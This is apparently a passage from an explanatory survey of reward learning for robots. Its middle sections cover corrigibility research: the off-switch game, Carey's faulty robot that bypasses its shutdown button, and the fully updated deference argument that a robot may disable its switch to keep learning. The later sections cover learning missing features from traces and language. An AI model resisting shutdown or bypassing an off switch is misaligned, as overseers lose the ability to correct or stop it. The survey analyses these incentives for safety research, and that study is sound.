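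So obedience and reward trade off even when the robot's model is perfect. A designer who makes the robot always obey gives up the reward the robot could gain by correcting the human's mistakes.

### Missing and superfluous features

Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if some θ in the hypothesis space makes it the best option. A robot that maximises an estimated reward can follow only undominated orders. If both weights must be negative, no choice of weights makes the long, high detour from the coffee cup example the best option, so the robot will never take it, however often the human orders it.

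If the weights can also be positive, the robot can obey, but it wrongly infers that she likes such paths. A larger hypothesis space therefore makes the robot more obedient without making its explanation correct.

The simulations show the same tendency. Each round had ten options, and the true reward depended on ten features. The researchers drew the weights and the feature values from standard Gaussians and set β to ½ (they write its reciprocal, 2). The robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ.

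| Robot's features | Obedience, compared with the correct model | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Lower | Can be negative |
| Some irrelevant ones added | Higher | Positive, and approaches the maximum |

When the robot's reward model was missing features, the person could be better off with a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant features did no lasting harm because the larger space still contained the true reward, so the estimate could converge to it. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

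Much of the difference in obedience comes from how many options can be best under some choice of feature weights. With one feature, only the options with the highest and lowest values can be best, so the robot can follow at most two of the ten possible orders. With nine or more randomly drawn features, any of the ten options can be best.

Obedience also depends on how the robot estimates θ. If the person follows the Boltzmann model, a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate follows her first order whenever that order is undominated, so no other robot that maximises an estimated reward is more likely to obey it. This result requires a loose limit on the size of the weights, because otherwise a single order can drive them to infinity. A robot that uses the MAP estimate or the posterior mean may not follow even an undominated first order, because its prior can outweigh the order.

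The maximum-likelihood robot also acts the same way with the wrong β, because the error only rescales its weights. A wrong β can change what the posterior-mean robot does, because β determines how much her orders count relative to the prior.

### Using disobedience as a test

Milli and colleagues turn the result about first orders into a test for missing features:

1. The robot obeys every order for an initial period.
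2. For each of these orders, it computes the θ that best explains that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under that θ.
3. If the two agree nearly every time, it starts acting on its estimate of θ from all the orders. If not, it keeps obeying.

With an initial period of ten orders, this robot earned more than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and did equally well when none were missing. A robot that fails this test still follows the human's orders, whereas Bobu and colleagues' robot learns less from a push it can't explain.

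The test can detect errors that an inferred β misses. In the earlier example with paths at three heights, the fitted β gave little reason for suspicion. But no weight on height ranks the middle path above both others, so if she divides her orders equally between the upper two paths, the half for the middle path fail the test (counting ties as failures).

A wrong reward model can also pass the test. If a person always orders the low path because the high one tips the cup, a dislike of height explains every order. The test also weakens as the number of features grows. In the simulated setting, a robot that lacked one of the ten features would still have nine, so every order would be undominated and the robot would always pass. A low score may also come from a careless person who gives orders that no sensible reward would recommend, even when the robot has every feature.

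### An error that no order can correct

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot whose reward function may contain a programming mistake. The robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The true reward for the risky action is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the code makes the robot compute this reward as 2 + 52θ.

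| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot computes it | 2 | 54 |

The robot can learn from her orders whether θ is 0 or 1, but if it is faulty, it prefers the risky action in both cases. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers her expected reward by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so her expected reward is negative whatever orders she gives.

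Carey then adds a shutdown option worth 0, available after the robot has committed to the risky action but before the harm occurs. The faulty robot values continuing at 2 or 54, so it carries on. The guarantees in the off-switch game and in Milli and colleagues' work don't apply, because they require a correct posterior over θ, and this robot misinterprets even the correct θ.

Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order makes the average reward positive again. The person first orders the safe action. A working robot takes it and earns 1, while a faulty one takes the risky action, shuts down when ordered and earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

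This fails if the robot can take a route on which she has no chance to order a shutdown. The faulty robot expects her to give that order only by mistake, but even a small chance of a mistake makes the bypass worthwhile. Carey examines two ways of changing the reward to prevent this:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot shut down, but a working robot does the same, so the person gains nothing.
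- A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected from that point works if the bypass costs a little. If the bypass brings even a slight benefit, for example because the robot can reuse the button's parts, the faulty robot takes it.

Milli and colleagues' test doesn't reliably catch such errors either. In another of Carey's examples, the person repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats the two as a single action. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but always carries out the worse action. A robot that can't measure tilt could make the same mistake with two paths of equal length and height, only one of which keeps the cup level.

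Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides everything else. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module, even if the robot's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks designers could build such a system within the CIRL framework, but doesn't construct one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a class of problems in which an agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward. It claims that no agent maximising a single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across the whole class. This result doesn't depend on a mistake in the reward. The paper instead proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, with those for safety ahead of the one for the task.

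### Refusals by a robot with a correct model

A robot can also have good reason to refuse a shutdown order when its model is right. The forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* changes three assumptions of the off-switch game, one at a time.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot can take action A, worth −1 each time, or B, worth +1. The robot proposes A, and the human tells it to shut down. It correctly concludes that A is bad, but 99 rounds remain in which it might gain from B. So instead of shutting down, it does nothing for that round and proposes B in the next. The problem disappears if the human can also answer "wait", because an order to shut down then implies that no other action is worth trying.

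A person may misjudge a long, complicated plan more often than a single action. If the robot knows that she sometimes rejects good plans, it may do better by ignoring her. Asking her only about small steps reduces her mistakes but requires many more questions.

Each question takes the human's time, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe, but it would interrupt her too often to be useful.

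In these cases the robot disobeys because doing so raises the person's own expected reward. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that when the robot has information the person lacks, the best policy also sometimes avoids shutdown, even if she is perfectly rational. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the argument's assumptions about the robot. An AI agent might not value learning at all, or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

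### When the robot has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot's only source of information about U is the human pressing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to shut down.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation, developed this into an argument called the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that is uncertain about the true objective might accept shutdown because people will pursue that objective better than it would by acting on its best guess. But it may do better still by avoiding shutdown, learning all it can from people and then pursuing the objective itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. A robot that foresees this has a reason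 to resist shutdown now.

In the laptop example, waiting for a person who never makes mistakes was worth 0.8. Suppose the robot can instead disable the switch, watch her until it knows whether she minds, and, if she does, take a detour worth 0.5 to her. This plan is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the robot prefers it to waiting.

If the model is right, the robot's resistance benefits her by 0.1 on average. But suppose the cup tips on both routes, which lowers her reward by 5, and the robot doesn't measure tilt. She would have switched it off and lost nothing. Instead, the robot correctly learns that she doesn't mind the laptop, crosses it, and leaves her with a reward of −4. The robot can therefore have an incentive to avoid shutdown even when its model is right, but the harm in this example depends on the model being wrong.

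Making the robot permanently uncertain doesn't solve the problem. The forum post *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out that a robot that expects no more evidence acts as if its reward were the average over its hypotheses, however uncertain it remains. A robot's caution comes from expecting to learn something, and that expectation can fade quickly.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) printed an exchange about the argument between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI and co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell replied that the off-switch result still holds. He said that if the robot plans to keep observing but isn't sure the person would allow it, it should tell her and let her object. He saw no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

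He also objected that a robot could become certain of a terrible objective only if its prior excluded every better objective. If the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that gives people 99.9% of the reward, they would probably still do far better than without the robot's help.

Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't need to be certain. It stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, and it can protect itself in advance because it foresees that moment. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a robot that does what people want, but they still couldn't shut it down or edit the rule. A commenter on the post about information gain accepts that outcome and calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible". In the discussion of the fragility post, another commenter doubts that strict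 obedience is desirable and would prefer a robot that asks when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the two sides disagree about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The coffee cup examples give Yudkowsky some support, since omitting only tilt made the robot nearly certain of the wrong weights. Russell's 99.9% would make such an error harmless, but the hypothesis that best predicts a person's behaviour may not serve her well in other situations. If the robot that inferred she liked height had disabled its off switch before it met the fourth path, she couldn't have stopped it from tipping the cup.

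## Teaching the robot a feature it lacks

A robot that ignores pushes it can't explain keeps spilling the coffee because it has no feature for tilt. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets a person teach the robot the missing feature. If the robot's estimate of β for a push falls below a threshold, it asks her to demonstrate the feature separately from the task. It then adds the feature to its reward and reinterprets the original push. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the method so that she can also build a whole reward by teaching one feature at a time.

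### Feature traces

The robot could ask the person for the feature's value in many different positions, but people are unreliable at giving such numbers, and the robot would need many of them. Bobu and colleagues instead ask for feature traces, which are motions along which the feature's value steadily falls. To teach tilt, she starts with the cup upside down and turns the wrist until the cup is upright. To teach closeness to a laptop, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She gives several traces from different starting positions, since repeating the same motion would add little.

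The robot then trains a small neural network φ, which takes the raw state (the positions of the joints and objects, or the rotation of the hand) and returns a feature value. For two states s and s′, the probability that s has the higher value is

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with feature values in place of rewards, so it allows for an unsteady hand. Training minimises the loss

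L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The first sum covers every pair of states from the same trace, where s is the earlier state. Suppose the robot records three states as she turns the cup upright, and the network gives them tilt values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. The first two values are in the wrong order, and the three pairs add 1.77 to the loss. Swapping those two values lowers this to 1.47.

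The first sum doesn't relate one trace to another. The network could score one trace from 10 down to 9 and another from 1 down to 0, thereby scoring an upright cup in the first trace as more tilted than an upside-down cup in the second. The second sum prevents this by covering pairs of starting states and pairs of final states from different traces. Each of its terms is smallest when the two states have equal values.

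A trace with 31 states, the average in the 2022 paper, provides 465 ordered pairs of states as training data, so ten provide 4,650. Ten traces provide only 90 pairs of two starts or two ends, so Bobu and colleagues gave each of those pairs about fifty times the weight. A person can also tell the robot that a trace starts or ends partway through the feature's range, which some complicated features require.

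### Going back to the push

The new feature joins the reward with a weight of zero. The robot then applies the one-at-a-time version of the feature-difference update to the push it couldn't explain, which normally changes only the new feature's weight. (Both papers print this update with a minus sign, which suits a cost. With a reward, the sign must be plus.)

The earlier robot, with weights of −2 on length and −1 on height, mistook a push onto the level detour for tolerance of long paths. Suppose it has now learned a tilt feature, and that the high and low paths each have a tilt total of 1.5, while the detour has none. The push changes tilt by −1.5, length by 1.0 and height by 0.1. With α = 1, the weight on tilt becomes −1.5 and the other two weights stay the same. The reward is now −4.70 for the detour, −4.85 for the high path and −5.25 for the low path, so the robot takes the detour because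 it avoids tilt.

A misleading β can still cause trouble. The wheelchair user from the earlier example gets a low β, so she may have to teach the robot about height, which it already measures. The person avoiding the hot lamp gets a high β, so the robot never asks about the lamp. The algorithm also doesn't recompute β after adding a feature, so if the person teaches the wrong feature, or teaches the right one badly, the robot still updates its weights from the push.

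### Tests with experts and novices

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert teach six features to a seven-jointed robot arm, and compared each learned feature with the true one in 10,000 states. Four traces were enough to learn height above the table and distance from a laptop. The hardest feature penalised passing over two objects or between them, and with ten traces the network learned only its rough shape. The network recovered the finer structure when given only the positions of the hand and the two objects, which suggests that irrelevant measurements had interfered with its learning.

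More generally, networks trained on the full input tended to pick up accidental correlations with irrelevant measurements. That input had 27 position coordinates and nine numbers for the hand's rotation, so in the main experiments the researchers trained each network on positions alone or on rotation alone. Nobody had to write a formula for tilt, but someone did have to choose rotation as the network's input. An automatic rule for choosing between positions and rotation was right about 85% of the time.

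The next experiment tested whether learned features lead to better rewards. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third that mattered. The experiment compared learning the missing feature from traces with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the reward directly from complete demonstrations. The network also received the two known features, and its demonstrations contained more states than the traces did. The rewards built on learned features were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), and they produced better paths. The deep network did not improve consistently with more demonstrations.

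In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features, using ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. The features they taught were far better than untrained networks, and their errors did not differ significantly from those of expert-taught features (p = 0.0964), though a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. When the robot lacked only one feature, a version taught by a novice led to better rewards than deep inverse reinforcement learning, even though the deep network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

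Bobu and colleagues found that when the robot had to learn its whole reward from scratch, expert-taught features beat the deep network overall, but novice-taught features no longer gave a significant advantage. They blame the mouse interface, which participants did complain about, but a robot that combines several noisy features also combines their errors.

The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether someone who has just grabbed a robot's arm can work out what was bothering her, as she would have to outside the study.

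### Starting with a very flexible reward

Deep inverse reinforcement learning doesn't require named features, so the person's true reward is less likely to lie outside the hypothesis space. But a flexible reward needs more data and greater variety in it. In one of Bobu and colleagues' examples, a person demonstrates a path that keeps the cup away from her laptop. Her path would also suit someone who wants the cup upright or who likes curved paths. A network can represent all of these preferences, so it needs demonstrations that distinguish them, and its reward may be wrong in situations far from those demonstrations.

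Flexibility also weakens the check on β. Suppose the hypothesis space of the robot that flagged the detour also includes, for each of the three paths, a reward of 1 for that path and 0 for the others. Whichever path she takes, one of these rewards gives that path a probability of about 99% at β = 5, so the robot never flags her choice.

More inputs can expose the error, but only if they conflict. Suppose the raw state doesn't show whether the cup is full, and the person steers a full cup around the laptop but lets an empty one pass over it. A flexible reward can explain either trip alone, so the robot has evidence that something is missing only when it compares the two.

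Feature expansive reward learning is a compromise between the two approaches. The feature can be a complicated function of the state, but the reward that uses it still has only a few weights, so the robot still can't explain some pushes. Traces also include states that good demonstrations avoid, such as an upside-down cup. However, a trace can't teach the robot about anything missing from the raw state.

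### Judging which behaviours are alike

Some features are hard to demonstrate. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, which a person may care about without knowing how to teach. Another approach is to ask the person which behaviours seem similar. *SIRL* (2023), short for similarity-based implicit representation learning, is named after this idea.

*What Matters to You?* (2023) uses such judgements to define how well a robot's representation matches a person's. Each judgement, called a triplet, is that one trajectory is more like a second than a third. Suppose trajectories A and C have the same length and height, but A keeps the cup level and C tips it. B is lower than A and also keeps the cup level. A robot that measures only length and height treats A and C as identical. A person worried about spills would judge A to be more like B than C, which shows that the robot's representation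 is missing something before the robot has tried to learn any weights.

According to *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), earlier methods for learning representations from human feedback, including feature traces and similarity judgements, either started from hand-defined features or learned from simple inputs such as positions. The paper's method uses people's preferences to adjust a representation of camera images.

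Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that matching the person's representation should be a goal in its own right, alongside learning the task, because people ultimately judge what a robot does. For example, the robot that learned to carry cups high was tracking height instead of tilt, and a performance test in the first kitchen would not have revealed this.

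*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) distinguishes methods that build an explicit structure, such as a list of features, from those that learn one implicitly while mapping inputs to behaviour, and notes that both involve trade-offs. With an explicit list, a person can at least see that tilt is missing.

### Features from language

A person can also just tell the robot to keep the cup upright. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to turn such corrections into features. The model goes through three steps:

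1. **Add.** It judges whether the current features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code to compute it.
2. **Generalise.** It infers the purpose of the correction and broadens features to match, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
3. **Mask.** It removes features that it judges irrelevant.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers tested FLEX in a grid world, using corrections such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." They compared it with three alternatives: an earlier method that only adds features, a method that starts with a long list and only removes them, and a single request to rewrite the whole list. A score of 1 means the robot took the best path, and 0 means it took the worst.

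| Method | Feature to add | Feature to broaden | Feature to remove | All three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Add only | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Remove only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Rewrite the list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

In separate tests of the three steps, the language model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit.

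Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm, with five rounds for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly better than the add-only method at the task, at understanding their intent and at avoiding unintended consequences. They rated it significantly better than the remove-only method only at understanding their intent. The researchers specified the preferences in advance, and these were widely shared, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

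FLEX can add features the designer didn't list, but a program must be able to compute them from the robot's description of the scene. In these tests, the description already labelled the laptop and the phone as electronic. The language model checks whether the features cover what the person said, but not whether any weights on those features explain what she did, which is what β measures.

Masking has its own risk because removing a feature shrinks the hypothesis space. If FLEX wrongly removes tilt, the robot will lack that feature again. Masking also goes against Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of too many features, but that advice suits a robot that receives plenty of input. With only a few demonstrations, irrelevant features can mislead the robot, so FLEX removes them.

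### Using words and motions together

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language to tell a flexible reward what to ignore. Their robot describes each state with 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of its hand and the locations of a person, a laptop and a table. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0). Training then adds a penalty to the usual maximum-entropy loss:

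Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s with number j changed at random) − r(s)|

where r is the reward given by the neural network and the sum runs over states and numbers. The penalty discourages the reward from depending on anything the language model marked as irrelevant. It doesn't forbid this, so the demonstrations can still override a wrong mark. Deleting the irrelevant numbers altogether worked poorly when the language model chose them, probably because a relevant number, once deleted, was lost for good.

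The researchers simulated people with 242 possible preferences for how a robot should hand over a mug. A version that received the instructions but no marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the penalty lowered regret by 44.8% compared with that version.

Instructions can be vague too. If the person says only "Stay away", a second language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path to infer what she was avoiding. Its answers included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Clarified instructions made the marks more accurate overall, mainly because the first model marked fewer irrelevant numbers as relevant. But it also kept slightly fewer of the relevant numbers, 88% instead of 91%, whereas it kept all of them when the instructions were clear from the start. Dropping a relevant number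 is the more worrying error for a robot that may be missing a feature.

Hwang and colleagues still assume that the 19 numbers contain everything the person cares about. The numbers include the hand's rotation, which covers tilt, but not whether the mug is full.

*QuickLAP* (2025) combines language with physical corrections. In a manipulation task, the error in the robot's reward weights was 0.102 when it learned from physical corrections alone, 0.043 from language alone and 0.044 from both. The language-only figure overstates what language can do alone, because the language model's prompt also described the physical correction. The researchers expect physical corrections to matter more when language is ambiguous. These errors measure how well the robot weighs features it already has, so they don't show whether it can discover a new one.

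Two other methods extend features the robot already has. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) lets context change how much a feature matters. The angle of a cup could matter more near electronics, for example, but a designer still has to supply the angle as a feature. *GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to infer the purpose behind demonstrations and apply it to new objects. In tests with more than 50 unseen objects, it did better than comparison methods based on appearance or wording. However, it relies on written descriptions of the objects, and it applies the inferred purpose even when the inference is uncertain.

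### Correcting a pretrained policy

Many newer robots start from a large pretrained policy, which maps camera images and instructions directly to actions. Such a robot may have no list of reward features to extend. *BEE* (2026) keeps the policy's proposed actions and uses human corrections to guide a second, smaller policy that adjusts those actions.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* also leaves the pretrained policy unchanged. A person nudges the arm with a handheld controller whenever it starts to go wrong. The robot then learns to make its own adjustments, so that its action becomes

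a = a_B + g B z

Here a_B is the pretrained policy's action for the seven joints, and g turns the adjustment off (0) or on (1). Each column of the matrix B is a direction of movement derived from the person's corrections, and z sets how far to move in each direction.

The robot doesn't need a reward feature that explains the person's nudge, but if the separate task reward leaves out tilt, the robot has no reason to keep the cup level. The matrix B also limits what the robot can learn. If none of its columns is a direction that turns the wrist, the robot can't learn to level the cup by turning its wrist, even if the task reward penalises every spill.
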